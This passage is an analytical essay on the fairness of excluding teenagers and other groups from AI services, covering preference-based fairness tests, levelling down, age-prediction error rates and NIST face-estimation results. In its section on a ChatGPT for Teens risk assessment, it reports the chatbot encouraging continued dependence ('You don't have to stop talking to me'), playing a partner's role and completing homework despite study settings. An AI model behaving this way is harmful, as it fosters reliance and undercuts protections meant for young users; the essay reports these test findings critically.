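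The test gives the same results as the Supreme Court in the two employment cases. Women at the Los Angeles water department would have kept more of their pay under the men's pension contribution rate, and women at Johnson Controls would have had more jobs open to them under the men's rule. Both employers therefore fail the test, and nobody has to decide whether their rules demeaned women.

However, any company that uses one rule for everyone passes this test automatically, because no group has a different rule to prefer. A bank that selects customers by postal code passes even if it turns away almost every member of an ethnic minority.

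Zafar and colleagues offer another test for rules like the bank's, called preferred impact. It requires every group to do at least as well as it would under a rule that gives all groups the same success rate. If that rule would give loans to 30 percent of each group, the bank may lend to 60 percent of one group and 35 percent of another, but not to 60 percent of one and 25 percent of the other.

A rule can satisfy preferred impact and still fail preferred treatment. This happened on the computer-generated cases, where 86 percent of one group got the favourable outcome but 96 percent would have got it from the other group's model. On the income data, rules that satisfied both tests were slightly less accurate than the equal-rate rule, perhaps because splitting the data left fewer examples for training each model. Zafar and colleagues also accept that equality is the better goal in some settings.

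### Three possible rules for teenagers

An invented example shows how preferred treatment applies to protective exclusion. Suppose a chatbot's full service is worth 5 to every teenager but does a harm of 200 to 3 percent of them. A restricted version is worth 3 but does the same harm to only 0.5 percent. The company can also ban teenagers, which is worth 0.

| Rule for teenagers | Value before harm | Share harmed | Average value |
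|---|---|---|---|
| Full service, as for adults | 5 | 3% | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Restricted version | 3 | 0.5% | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Ban | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Suppose that adults also value the full service at 5 and that it harms one in 1,000 of them, so it is worth 4.8 to the average adult. Adults would lose by switching to either of the teenagers' alternatives, so the company only has to check that teenagers wouldn't do better under the adults' rule. Both the restricted version and the ban pass this test, because they are worth 2 and 0 to the average teenager, while the full service is worth −1. The company may therefore ban teenagers even though the restricted version would serve them better, since the test compares only the rules that the company actually uses.

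Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, prove that any test that accepts every envy-free result can accept one that leaves all users worse off than identical treatment would. In their example, everyone wants the same outcome, and two other outcomes are worth nothing to anybody. The company does best by giving one worthless outcome to half its users and the other to the rest. Nobody envies anyone, because both outcomes are worthless to everyone. If the company had to treat everyone identically, it would choose the outcome they all want.

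Kim and colleagues suggest adding a minimum level of benefit, either for users in total or for each person. A simple form of this requirement would have the chatbot company compare its rule for teenagers with every alternative it could reasonably offer. The ban would fail that comparison because of the restricted version. American discrimination law already involves a similar comparison when a claimant identifies a less harmful practice that the employer refuses to adopt. The company could still argue that offering a second version is unreasonable, for instance because building and testing it would cost more than a small firm can afford.

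The averages also don't show that teenagers' interests conflict. The full service would not harm 97 percent of them, and they would get 5 from it, compared with 3 from the restricted version or nothing if they were excluded. If the company gives 1,000 teenagers the restricted version instead of the full one, these 970 lose a total of 1,940. Another 25 avoid a serious harm and gain a total of 4,950. The last five suffer the harm anyway and lose a total of 10 because the restricted version is less useful. The group gains 3,000 overall, but most of the teenagers are worse off.

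Someone who defends judging by the average can reply that nobody knows in advance who the 3 percent are. If a teenager knows nothing about her risk except her age, the full service has an expected value of −1 for her too, so she should prefer the restricted version even though she is probably one of the 97 percent. People buy insurance for the same reason. This argument is weaker when she or the company has good evidence that her risk is below average.

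### From groups to individuals

Even without evidence about individuals, a designer can change the result by grouping users differently. Suppose half the teenagers are under 16, and the full service harms 5 percent of them but only 1 percent of those aged 16 or 17. The full service is then worth −5 on average to the younger half and 3 to the older half. If the restricted version prevents five sixths of the harm in both halves, it is worth about 1.3 to the younger half and 2.7 to the older half. Teenagers as a whole are still better off with the restricted version, but 16- and 17-year-olds are worse off.

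Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, raise a related problem about measures that equalise accuracy or error rates between groups. Others have defended these measures with a principle of fair chances, but Castro and Loi argue that the principle concerns the chances of individuals. Equal group averages do not give two people equal chances. A model that is correct for 90 percent of women may be correct for nearly all women with long work histories and for far fewer of those without.

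Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, therefore apply envy-freeness to each person, requiring that nobody prefer another person's outcome to their own. Bob may get a credit card with a higher annual fee than Alice's if its rewards suit him better. By this standard, a ban on teenagers fails if even one of them would prefer the service adults get.

A company can't compare every pair of users, including those who have yet to sign up, so it would have to check a sample. Balcan and colleagues show that a fairly small sample is enough if the system combines sufficiently simple rules. Without this limit on the rules, the sample needed can grow exponentially with the number of facts about each user. In their worst case, with ten facts per person, checking more than half a million people would not be enough.

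Kim and colleagues think that envy-freeness for individuals asks too much. They imagine a university assigning graduates to job interviews. If a student with low grades wants the same interview as one with high grades, she will envy him, but the university has not treated her unfairly. They start instead from individual fairness, a 2012 definition by Dwork and colleagues that requires similar outcomes for similar people. If i and j are two people:

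D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

Here π(i) is the set of person i's chances of each outcome under the system, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand.

Individual fairness can also be too strict. If three equally good graduates each have a different favourite employer, the university cannot give them all what they want, because it must give them similar chances of meeting each employer. Preference-informed fairness lets the university depart from similar treatment if the person affected likes the result at least as much as similar treatment. Formally, for each person i and every other person j, there must be an alternative outcome for i that is close enough to j's outcome to satisfy the individual fairness inequality and that i likes no more than what she actually gets.

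For age limits, the result therefore depends on d, the measure of difference. If the designer counts a 17-year-old as nearly the same as an adult, the company must offer her the adult service or something she likes at least as much, but if the designer counts her as very different, the company may offer her nothing. People who disagree about age limits will disagree about d for the same reasons.

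The four tests treat the ban on teenagers differently:

| Test | What it requires | Does the ban pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred treatment | Each group does at least as well under its own rule as under another group's | Yes, because 0 is more than −1 |
| Preferred impact | Each group does at least as well as under a rule that benefits all groups equally | It passes against a ban on everyone, but fails against a rule that gives both groups 2 |
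| Individual envy-freeness | Nobody would get more from someone else's outcome | No, if some teenagers would be safe with the full service |
| Preference-informed fairness | Similar people get similar outcomes, or outcomes they like at least as much | Only if teenagers count as different enough from adults |

Kim and colleagues also sketch a group version of their test, which requires each member of the protected group to like their outcome at least as much as the one they would get under equal access. A company could then exclude the teenagers who would rather be excluded, but not the others. A self-exclusion scheme for gamblers works similarly.

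### Fairness without demographic data

Group-based tests usually require the designer to know who belongs to which group, but many companies do not record race or disability. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, describe software that learns to sort people into groups from the rest of their data while training a separate model for each group. For its own group, each model should be at least as accurate as a single model for everybody, a condition they call rationality, and at least as accurate as any other group's model.

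On a German credit dataset, Cai and colleagues' method was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a single model and 66 percent for separate models for men and women. It was also more accurate than both on the other four datasets they used. But on a dataset about reoffending, about 13 percent of people got a wrong prediction that one of the other available models would have got right. The researchers acknowledge that their definition does not require every individual to prefer the assigned model.

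Learning groups in this way also does not guarantee that they are unrelated to protected characteristics. On the reoffending data, Cai and colleagues left race out of the inputs, but the groups the software found still differed in their mix of race, sex and age. A company that used such groups would still have to check for indirect discrimination. It would also struggle to tell an excluded person which group she was in, because the groups have no names.

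### Who decides what people prefer

Under preferred treatment, the designer chooses which outcome counts as beneficial and works out how often each group would get it, without asking anyone what they prefer. This is reasonable for loans, since most applicants want one, but much less so for a chatbot, where the company has to assign values to both the pleasure of a conversation and the harm of an eating disorder.

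Small errors in these numbers can reverse the result. In the example, the ban passes only if the full service harms more than 2.5 percent of teenagers, the rate at which the harm cancels out the benefit of 5. If a company studied 1,000 teenagers and found 30 harmed, the usual margin of error would run from about 1.9 to 4.1 percent, and the company could choose whichever end of that range suited it. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point would take about 4,500 teenagers.

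Balcan and colleagues are more optimistic, at least about advertising, where they consider click-through rate an "excellent proxy" for how much people benefit. That may be close enough for most products, but a man with a gambling addiction may click on every casino advert he sees. If designers treat such clicks as preferences, they will conclude that vulnerable people want the things that harm them.

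Asking people directly, as opt-in systems do, avoids some of this guesswork. But people's answers change. A gambler may want to be shut out on Sunday and let back in on Friday night. And a teenager who has never used the full service cannot easily say how much she would value it. Kim and colleagues also warn that systems may learn the preferences of minorities less accurately, which would make the test less reliable for the people it is meant to protect.

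The calculation can also leave out insult. A bank might send customers over 70 to a simplified website that offers better interest rates than the ordinary site but addresses them like children. Many would object despite the better rates. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Hellman, and accept that fairness may sometimes require treating people as equals even against their own preferences. A designer could try to count humiliation as a harm, but would then have to estimate how bad it feels.

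### Equality that helps nobody

Much of the appeal of preference-based tests is that they avoid a weakness of strict equality. In the example, the best available service for teenagers is worth 2 on average and the adult service is worth 4.8. To make the two groups equally well off, the company would have to make the adult service worse. This is called levelling down, and the philosopher Derek Parfit made it a famous objection to the view that equality is good in itself.

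In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen applies the objection to three kinds of equality that researchers often demand of algorithms. In his examples, a hospital uses software to decide whether tumours are malignant. Missing a malignant tumour can be fatal, and treating a benign one has very bad side effects.

The first fairness criterion, equal rates of diagnosis, can require wrong diagnoses. Suppose that half the tumours in the majority group are malignant but only a fifth of those in the minority. Software that is always right will then diagnose cancer much more often in the majority. To bring both groups to a fifth, the hospital would have to tell 30 of every 100 majority patients that their malignant tumours were harmless.

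Requiring equal accuracy can be just as harmful. If the software correctly diagnoses 99 percent of majority patients and 95 percent of minority patients, and nobody can improve the lower figure, the hospital can equalise the two rates only by misdiagnosing four more majority patients in every 100.

Thomsen's last case concerns the balance between false alarms and missed tumours. An untreated tumour kills majority patients but not minority patients, and the software raises more false alarms for the majority and misses more tumours in the minority. The hospital could equalise the balance by missing more tumours in majority patients, who would die of them. Thomsen concludes that none of these kinds of equality is worth pursuing for its own sake.

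*Giving Up Levelling Down* (Brown 2003) explains a well-known egalitarian answer. People who think equality is good in itself must find some value in it even when it comes from making the better-off worse off, but they can deny that such a change is ever an improvement overall. On this view, equal accuracy at 95 percent is better in one respect and much worse in others, so the hospital should not change its software.

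Thomsen replies that this does not justify the usual measures. Egalitarians care about how well people's whole lives go, and a group's diagnostic accuracy may have little to do with that. If the software were more accurate for a poor minority than for a rich majority, making it worse for the poor could satisfy a rule of equal accuracy, but few egalitarians would want that.

A stronger defence of equality is that requiring it could push developers to improve the software for minority patients. In Thomsen's example, nobody can do this, but a real hospital rarely knows that until someone has spent money trying. If a regulator insists on equal accuracy, majority patients and their doctors also have a reason to demand better data on the minority. Levelling down then serves as a threat meant to produce improvement. But a fine or a deadline could put the same pressure on the hospital without misdiagnosing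 anyone in the meantime.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, reject strict equality as a default and propose minimum standards for every group. Others keep equality as a goal but limit how a designer may reach it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality between groups with a baseline for each group, which makes levelling down impossible. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) likewise requires that no group have a higher error rate than it had under the original model.

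These limits work well for diagnosis, where a hospital can improve one patient's result without changing another's, but badly when the number of places is fixed. If a biased model gives men 80 of a university's 100 places, every extra woman the university admits displaces a man. A rule that no group may be made worse off would therefore protect the men's advantage regardless of how they got it.

Whether a rule levels down can also depend on disputed facts. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) discusses Savulescu and Cameron, who supported locking down only the elderly during the COVID-19 pandemic. They argued that keeping everyone at home would be levelling down. That is true only if confining younger people doesn't benefit older people, but a general lockdown may have slowed the spread of the virus to them. Likewise, stopping a chatbot from flirting with all users is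 levelling down only if it doesn't benefit teenagers whom the age model misclassifies as adults.

### Harm instead of equality

Thomsen argues instead that indirect discrimination by an algorithm is bad "when and because it causes harm". He first asks which results are bad for the people who receive them. In diagnosis, any mistake is bad for the patient. In a parole decision, any "high risk" label is bad for the prisoner, even a correct one, and a mistaken "low risk" label is good for him. Patients therefore care about accuracy, while prisoners care about which mistakes the software makes. For the same reason, accuracy may not measure what people prefer in the reoffending data that Cai and colleagues used.

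In this account, a bad result counts as harm only if someone could have avoided it. If retraining would raise accuracy for minority patients from 95 to 97 percent without making anyone else worse off, using the old software harms them. If neither retraining nor a human doctor could do better, the software's lower accuracy for them does not count as harm, although they still suffer from its mistakes.

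University admissions are harder for Thomsen to explain because, when there are 100 places, retraining the software changes who gets in but not how many people it rejects. Thomsen answers that the total harm can still differ, because the same rejection can do more damage to some people than to others. A rich applicant may have other ways into a good career that a poor one lacks. Because past discrimination has left many minority groups poorer, shifting rejections onto them usually increases the total harm.

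Thomsen also counts the effects of unequal treatment itself. If a hospital used software to diagnose the majority and flipped a coin for the minority, minority patients would suffer from wrong diagnoses. Once they found out, they would also feel humiliated, and other people might take the practice as evidence that these patients mattered less. Thomsen can therefore count insult as a harm, which he could not do if he counted only loans or correct diagnoses.

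The account has trouble explaining what is unfair when the victims are no more vulnerable than anyone else and never learn what happened. Suppose that faulty software rejects ten well-qualified women and admits ten weaker male applicants who are just as well off. Rejecting the women does no more harm than rejecting the men would have, and nobody feels insulted. Most people would still say that the software treated the women unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which concern how someone fares next to others, from complaints that do not depend on a comparison. The women have a comparative complaint, and adding up harm does not capture it. Thomsen's view allows for this, since he does not argue that only harm can make discrimination bad.

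Acting on Thomsen's account can also conflict with the law. He writes that developers will often have to treat groups differently on purpose to minimise harm. For example, a British lender might approve borrowers from a poorer ethnic group at a lower score because a refusal hurts them more. Even if this reduced the total harm, it would carry the same legal risk as setting a separate abstention threshold for each racial group.

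## Whether exclusion systems pick out the right people

Arguments for and against exclusion mostly assume that a system excludes the people its designers intend it to. But a rule that is fair to teenagers can still do harm if the system excludes many adults or admits many teenagers. Age checks are a good test case because their results can be checked against a user's date of birth. It is harder to check whether a gambler would have lost the month's rent if a betting company hadn't closed his account.

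### What is known about ChatGPT

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age prediction system had at times classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, adds that about 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week. The figure came out of a dispute over a planned "adult mode" with erotic chat. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the plan in January, partly because members expected minors to get around the protections. In early March, the company postponed the launch indefinitely.

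Twelve percent of 100 million is 12 million, but the number of minors in the adult service may be much lower. OpenAI now puts anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 into ChatGPT for Teens, so a missed prediction matters only for minors who have not given their real age. Neither The Decoder nor Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, explains how OpenAI measured the rate. OpenAI does not appear to have published a later figure. It says on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate there.

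OpenAI does not appear to have published how often ChatGPT's age-detection system classes adults as minors, and the evidence consists of complaints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers who were given the teenage version, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about topics that interest teenagers may cause the errors. If so, a teacher planning lessons would be more likely than most adults to be misclassified. The complaints show that the system wrongly excludes some adults, but not how often, because adults it classes correctly have no reason to complain.

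### One million users

Because most users are adults, even a low error rate among them can put many adults in a restricted service meant for minors. Suppose a chatbot has one million users, of whom 10 percent are minors. If the system misses 12 percent of the 100,000 minors, 12,000 stay in the adult service and 88,000 go into the restricted one. If it also flags 5 percent of the 900,000 adults as minors, a rate chosen only for illustration, 45,000 adults go into the restricted service and make up about a third of its users.

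| Share of adults flagged | Adults restricted | Minors restricted | Adults as a share of those restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 88,000 | 9% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 88,000 | 34% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 88,000 | 51% |

The result also depends on who uses the service. If only 2 percent of the million users were minors, the same error rates would restrict 17,600 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three quarters of the restricted users would be adults. Each adult's risk of being restricted would still be 5 percent. A company that copies an age check from a teenagers' game to a tax-advice service should therefore expect a much larger share of its exclusions to be wrongful, even if the software is just as accurate.

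OpenAI's policy of using the teenage version when in doubt misclassifies fewer minors but more adults. Suppose that a more cautious setting halves the missed minors to 6 percent but doubles the flagged adults to 10 percent. It protects 6,000 more minors and restricts 45,000 more adults, or 7.5 adults for each minor. The change is worthwhile, by the reasoning behind the threshold formula, if each of those minors gains, on average, more than 7.5 times what each of those adults loses. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for ChatGPT without the second error rate.

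### Estimating age from a face

Much more is known about software that estimates age from a photograph. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuing test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which any developer can enter. NIST runs each algorithm on about 11 million photographs from US visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices, and compares the estimates with recorded ages. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. The best had an average error of 2.6 years on visa photographs, down from 4.3 years for the best algorithm in 2014 on the same photographs.

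An average error of 2.6 years is impressive for most purposes but large for a rule that has an exact age cutoff. Where the legal age is 18, shops and websites therefore often use a policy called Challenge 25, which requires anyone who looks under 25 to provide other proof of age. NIST calls a minor who passes without a challenge a false positive, which is a missed exclusion. An adult who is challenged is a false negative, and she is wrongfully excluded if she cannot or will not provide the proof, but otherwise only delayed.

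Algorithms more often fail to exclude children who are close to 18. Regula's algorithm, one of the most accurate, judged 0.1 percent of 14-year-olds to be 25 or over, but 2.4 percent of 17-year-olds. The best algorithm would have let 1.9 percent of 17-year-olds through without a challenge, and the worst 52 percent. These figures come from the immigration-office photographs, which staff took with good lighting and a plain background. The algorithms were generally less accurate on webcam pictures from border crossings, so they may well make more errors on a selfie taken in a dark bedroom.

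NIST did not test what happens when people can try again. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the age estimates rose and fell as he talked, smiled and frowned. If a 17-year-old had a 2.4 percent chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, she would have about a 22 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Her real chance is probably lower, because part of the error stays the same from one picture to the next.

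The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and NIST ran age-estimation algorithms on 1,991 of the pictures. Hanaoka and colleagues found that the first six algorithms almost always overestimated his age, typically by around five years, and nobody knows why. The software probably underestimates some other people's ages repeatedly. An adult in that group would fail one age check after another while most people her age passed.

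### How a safety margin works

Challenge 25 has a margin of seven years above the legal age. Suppose an algorithm's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 3.5 years. With no margin, a 17-year-old passes if the estimate is at least one year too high, which happens 39 percent of the time. With the margin, the estimate must be at least eight years too high, which happens about 1 percent of the time.

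The margin also makes the software challenge more young adults. It raises a 19-year-old's chance of being challenged from 39 percent to 96 percent, and a 30-year-old's from almost nothing to about 8 percent. Raising the challenge age can never let more minors through or challenge fewer adults, because every age estimate that passes the higher threshold would also have passed the lower one.

NIST's results for two algorithms, from Regula and the British company Yoti, follow this pattern:

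| Result | Regula, challenge age 25 | Regula, challenge age 28 | Yoti, challenge age 25 | Yoti, challenge age 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds let through | 2.4% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 18-year-olds challenged | 96.0% | 99.2% | 91.3% | 97.6% |
| 20-year-olds challenged | 88.0% | 96.9% | 75.8% | 92.7% |
| All adults aged 18 to 71 challenged | 12.6% | 19.0% | 9.2% | 15.2% |

The last row makes the burden look mild because it counts every year of age equally, but the challenges fall overwhelmingly on people aged 18 to 24. Those seven years are 13 percent of the 54 years of age counted, so Regula's 12.6 percent is about what perfect software would produce under the same policy. Better software would let more minors be caught with a smaller margin, but as long as the challenge age is 25, an 18-year-old who looks her age will still be challenged.

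Hanaoka and colleagues chose not to discount the inconvenience to young adults, because the policy exists only to make up for imperfect technology. They had considered doing so on the grounds that young adults should expect age checks, as they do when buying alcohol. Their decision seems right to the extent that an 18-year-old has the same legal right to the service as a 50-year-old. How much an 18-year-old loses depends on whether she has a document that proves her age.

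### Sex and region of birth

NIST compares people born in six regions: East Africa, West Africa, East Europe, South Asia, South-East Asia and East Asia. It uses birthplace as a rough substitute for ethnicity, for which it has no reliable records. In *FATE*, a presentation of the results, Hanaoka (2025) reported average errors for each group ranging from 1.8 years for men born in East Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Errors were generally larger for women than for men.

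The gaps can be much wider for the mistakes that matter in an age check. These are the shares of 17-year-olds whom three of the algorithms would have let through under Challenge 25:

| 17-year-olds born in | Regula | Yoti | Innovatrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa, girls | 7% | 11% | 17% |
| East Africa, boys | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2% |
| East Asia, girls | 1.3% | 12% | 1.4% |
| East Asia, boys | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
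| East Europe, girls | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| East Europe, boys | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

With the Innovatrics algorithm, about one East African girl in six would have passed as 25 or older, compared with one East African boy in 50 and none of the East European boys tested. Because the samples are small, the girls' rate of 17 percent is uncertain by about four points either way, but that cannot explain the gap. If the age limit is meant as protection, these girls are the least protected. One algorithm from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology showed the opposite pattern between the sexes, letting through 76 percent of East African boys and 39 percent of East African girls.

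Men can be wrongly excluded more often than women. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 a new algorithm from Entrust wrongly challenged 6.0 percent of women and 12.8 percent of men. These were the lowest and second-lowest rates NIST had recorded, but men were still more than twice as likely to be challenged. One possible reason is that the software tends to estimate women as older than men of the same age. This would spare adult women some challenges but let more girls through, so both sexes could have reason to complain.

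The gaps are narrowing. In a February 2026 update, a new algorithm from the American company ROC had an average error of 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 years for West African men, the lowest of any algorithm for both groups, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. The newest entries in the May update also showed smaller differences between groups. Figures for a named product may therefore be out of date within months, though a website that bought its software in 2024 may still be running the old version.

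None of this shows whom ChatGPT's age prediction wrongly excludes. It relies on how people use their accounts, not on their faces, so its biases could be quite different. When an adult appeals with a selfie, the face-based check could add its own errors. If that check also tends to take her for a minor, she needs an identity document to correct the mistake.

### How equal accuracy can hide unequal burdens

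Average error treats an estimate three years too high the same as one three years too low. Suppose an algorithm always estimates people in one group as three years older than they are and people in another as three years younger. Its average error is three years for both groups, so a company could truthfully advertise equal accuracy. With a cut-off at 18 and no margin, it would admit 15-year-olds from the first group and turn away 20-year-olds from the second. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore warn that average error is the wrong measure for deciding whether someone is old enough.

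The share of correct decisions has a similar weakness. In the example of one million users, the system misplaces 12,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so it is right 94.3 percent of the time. But a system that classed everybody as an adult would still be right 90 percent of the time.

Now suppose that two ethnic groups each have 10,000 minors and 90,000 adults:

| Group | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Total errors | Correct decisions |
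|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,200 (12%) | 4,500 (5%) | 5,700 | 94.3% |
| Second | 3,900 (39%) | 1,800 (2%) | 5,700 | 94.3% |

The system is equally accurate for both groups, but children in the second group are more than three times as likely to miss out on protection, and adults in the first group are two and a half times as likely to lose the full service. Which group is worse off depends on how harmful each mistake is, and supporters and critics of protective exclusion disagree about that. A company should therefore publish both error rates for each group, not just a combined score.

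Even if every group had the same rates of both mistakes, some people would still bear a greater burden. If the system wrongly places 5 percent of adults in each group in the teenage version, those without a passport or a working camera will find it harder to get out.

### What outsiders need to know

To judge an age check, an outsider needs to know what share of minors it misses and what share of adults it wrongly flags, at each age near the limit and for each sex and ethnic group. They also need the share of minors among all users to work out how many of the restricted people are adults. The company should give the test's date and cut-off, since either can change the result. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reports that the ranking of algorithms changes with the cut-off, the weight given to each age, the people in the photographs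 and the image resolution.

How the company learned people's true ages matters just as much. The easiest method is to count successful appeals, but many people never appeal. If only a fifth of the 45,000 wrongly restricted adults proved their age, the company would count 9,000 mistakes and report an error rate of 1 percent instead of 5. A better method would be to invite a random sample of users, including those the system had classed as adults, to verify their ages. Even this would probably miss some minors, because some users would refuse, and those who had lied about their age would have the most reason to.

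Publishing detailed figures also lets others catch mistakes in the summaries. Hanaoka and colleagues combine the rates for different ages into a single measure of how often minors get through. They say they gave most weight to 17-year-olds because they assumed older teenagers are more likely to try. For Yoti's newest algorithm in the August 2025 update, the combined figure under Challenge 25 is 1.6 percent. But weighting the same update's rates for ages 14 to 17 as they describe gives about 5 percent. Giving most weight to 14-year-olds produces 1.6 percent, which suggests the weights were reversed. A buyer who saw only the combined figure would think the software lets through less than a third as many minors as it probably does.

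NIST could also be more open about its test photographs. In a letter, 5Rights Foundation and Human Rights Watch (2023) asked it to disclose more about them to organisations and researchers concerned with children's and human rights, so that they could assess how age estimation is likely to affect children in practice. NIST has good reasons not to release the photographs, since they come from visa files and arrests and developers could train on them, but it could still describe who is in them.

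It is hard to see how knowing that the system misses 12 percent of minors would help a 16-year-old evade it, though OpenAI could object to publishing such figures on those grounds, as it might for its identity checks on cybersecurity users. The company would have more to fear from embarrassment, or from lawsuits by the families of children the system missed. Those are reasons for a regulator to require the figures from every large service at once, so that no company suffers for publishing first.

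## Whether people correctly excluded are better off

A 14-year-old whom an age check correctly excludes may still be worse off without the service. It may have done her more good than harm, or she may replace it with something more dangerous. The formula for deciding whom to exclude depends on knowing how much harm exclusion prevents, but companies and governments often report figures that are easier to collect.

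The number of accounts a company has removed or restricted shows how much enforcement has taken place, and tests of a restricted service show whether it behaves as the company promised. Neither shows whether teenagers sleep better, feel less distressed or hurt themselves less often. People whose accounts are deleted can open new ones, and a teenager whose chatbot refuses to provide a dangerous diet can find one on another site. To find out whether teenagers are better off, researchers have to measure their wellbeing and estimate what it would have been without the exclusion.

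### What the tests of ChatGPT for Teens found

The most detailed tests of ChatGPT's restrictions are in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Testers posed as teenagers and sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half in the five weeks before ChatGPT for Teens launched on August 18 and half afterwards.

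Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role play, although it answered as a partner would when a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?" It generally didn't give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder asked for a minimum number of calories, ChatGPT declined and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician.

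ChatGPT did worse at getting teenagers help from other people. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The institute's assessment compares the replies to these prompts before and after the launch:

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
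| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77 to 74 percent amounts to about six prompts in 201 and could easily be chance. The drop in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss, because it came mainly from a few subjects. On depression, ChatGPT named a hotline in 63 percent of replies before the launch and 3 percent afterwards. On suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88 to 77 percent, but on substance use it rose from 4 to 58 percent. ChatGPT also largely stopped asking the questions doctors use to judge how urgent a danger is, such as whether a teenager felt faint at that moment.

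The alerts for parents failed when tested. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent's account received an alert. Alerts came only from accounts on which testers had discussed such subjects for weeks. In the homework tests, ChatGPT suggested Study Mode in 91 percent of runs but still completed all 80 assignments. It also kept talking like a friend, and told one tester "You don't have to stop talking to me" when she mentioned that her other friends thought she talked to it too much.

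Fried (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* that OpenAI disputes much of this. The company says many alert tests took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute found that some links were more than three hours old, the minimum OpenAI had given it, so the delay explains only part of the failure. OpenAI has a better answer about age prediction. In the institute's seven-day test, accounts registered to 19-year-olds never moved to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13, but OpenAI says a prediction can take two weeks.

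OpenAI also says, based on its own, larger data, that it displayed more hotline resources to under-18s during the same period. Both sides could be right, since the total could rise if more teenagers talked about a crisis, even if each was less likely to see a hotline. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the rate at which it shows hotlines in these conversations. The institute also counts it as a failure of Study Hours that teenagers can leave Study Mode during the hours their parents have set. OpenAI says it allowed this on purpose after consulting teenagers and education experts.

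Even if every figure is right, the tests measure how ChatGPT answers testers posing as teenagers, not anyone's health. They also compare two restricted versions, because OpenAI already limited teenage accounts before August 18. They therefore cannot show whether a teenager is safer with ChatGPT for Teens than with the adult version or no chatbot. The institute acknowledges that changes to the underlying model between July and September could explain some of the differences.

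### A restricted service or none

The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It urged OpenAI to exclude teenagers, and anyone it had not verified as an adult, until independent tests show that the safeguards work. Good answers about algebra cannot make up for bad ones about suicide, because the rating is not an average. For five especially severe harms, the institute requires ChatGPT to respond properly to at least 95 percent of the prompts that call for outside help. ChatGPT fell short on three of them: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs that have lost touch with reality.

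The institute also worries that the alerts could give parents false confidence. A mother who expects an alert if her son is in danger may assume he is safe when none comes, and ask him fewer questions. This is a strong reason for OpenAI to describe the alerts more accurately, but a weaker reason to exclude teenagers, because OpenAI could correct the description and keep the service.

The rating compares ChatGPT with a standard, but anyone deciding whether to exclude teenagers should compare it with what those teenagers would use instead. The Youth AI Safety Institute does not oppose restricted services in principle. In August, before the institute had tested the new version, its *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* called "distinct, age-appropriate experiences for minors" the right direction.

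The invented chatbot from the comparison of three rules for teenagers shows how much depends on the alternative. Its full service seriously harms 3 percent of teenagers and its restricted version harms 0.5 percent. Suppose that under a ban, a share s of teenagers switch to an unrestricted service elsewhere and the rest go without. The ban then harms fewer teenagers than the restricted version only if:

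3% × s < 0.5%

So s must be below one in six. If a quarter of teenagers switched, the ban would harm 0.75 percent of them, 1.5 times as many as the restricted version, and those who obeyed the ban would also lose a useful service. But if the restricted version worked badly and harmed 2 percent, the ban would do less harm as long as fewer than two thirds switched. The institute's results matter because every failed safeguard strengthens the case for a ban. The calculation also depends on how many teenagers a ban would actually stop, and Australia has tried banning them from holding social media accounts.

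### Australia's first year

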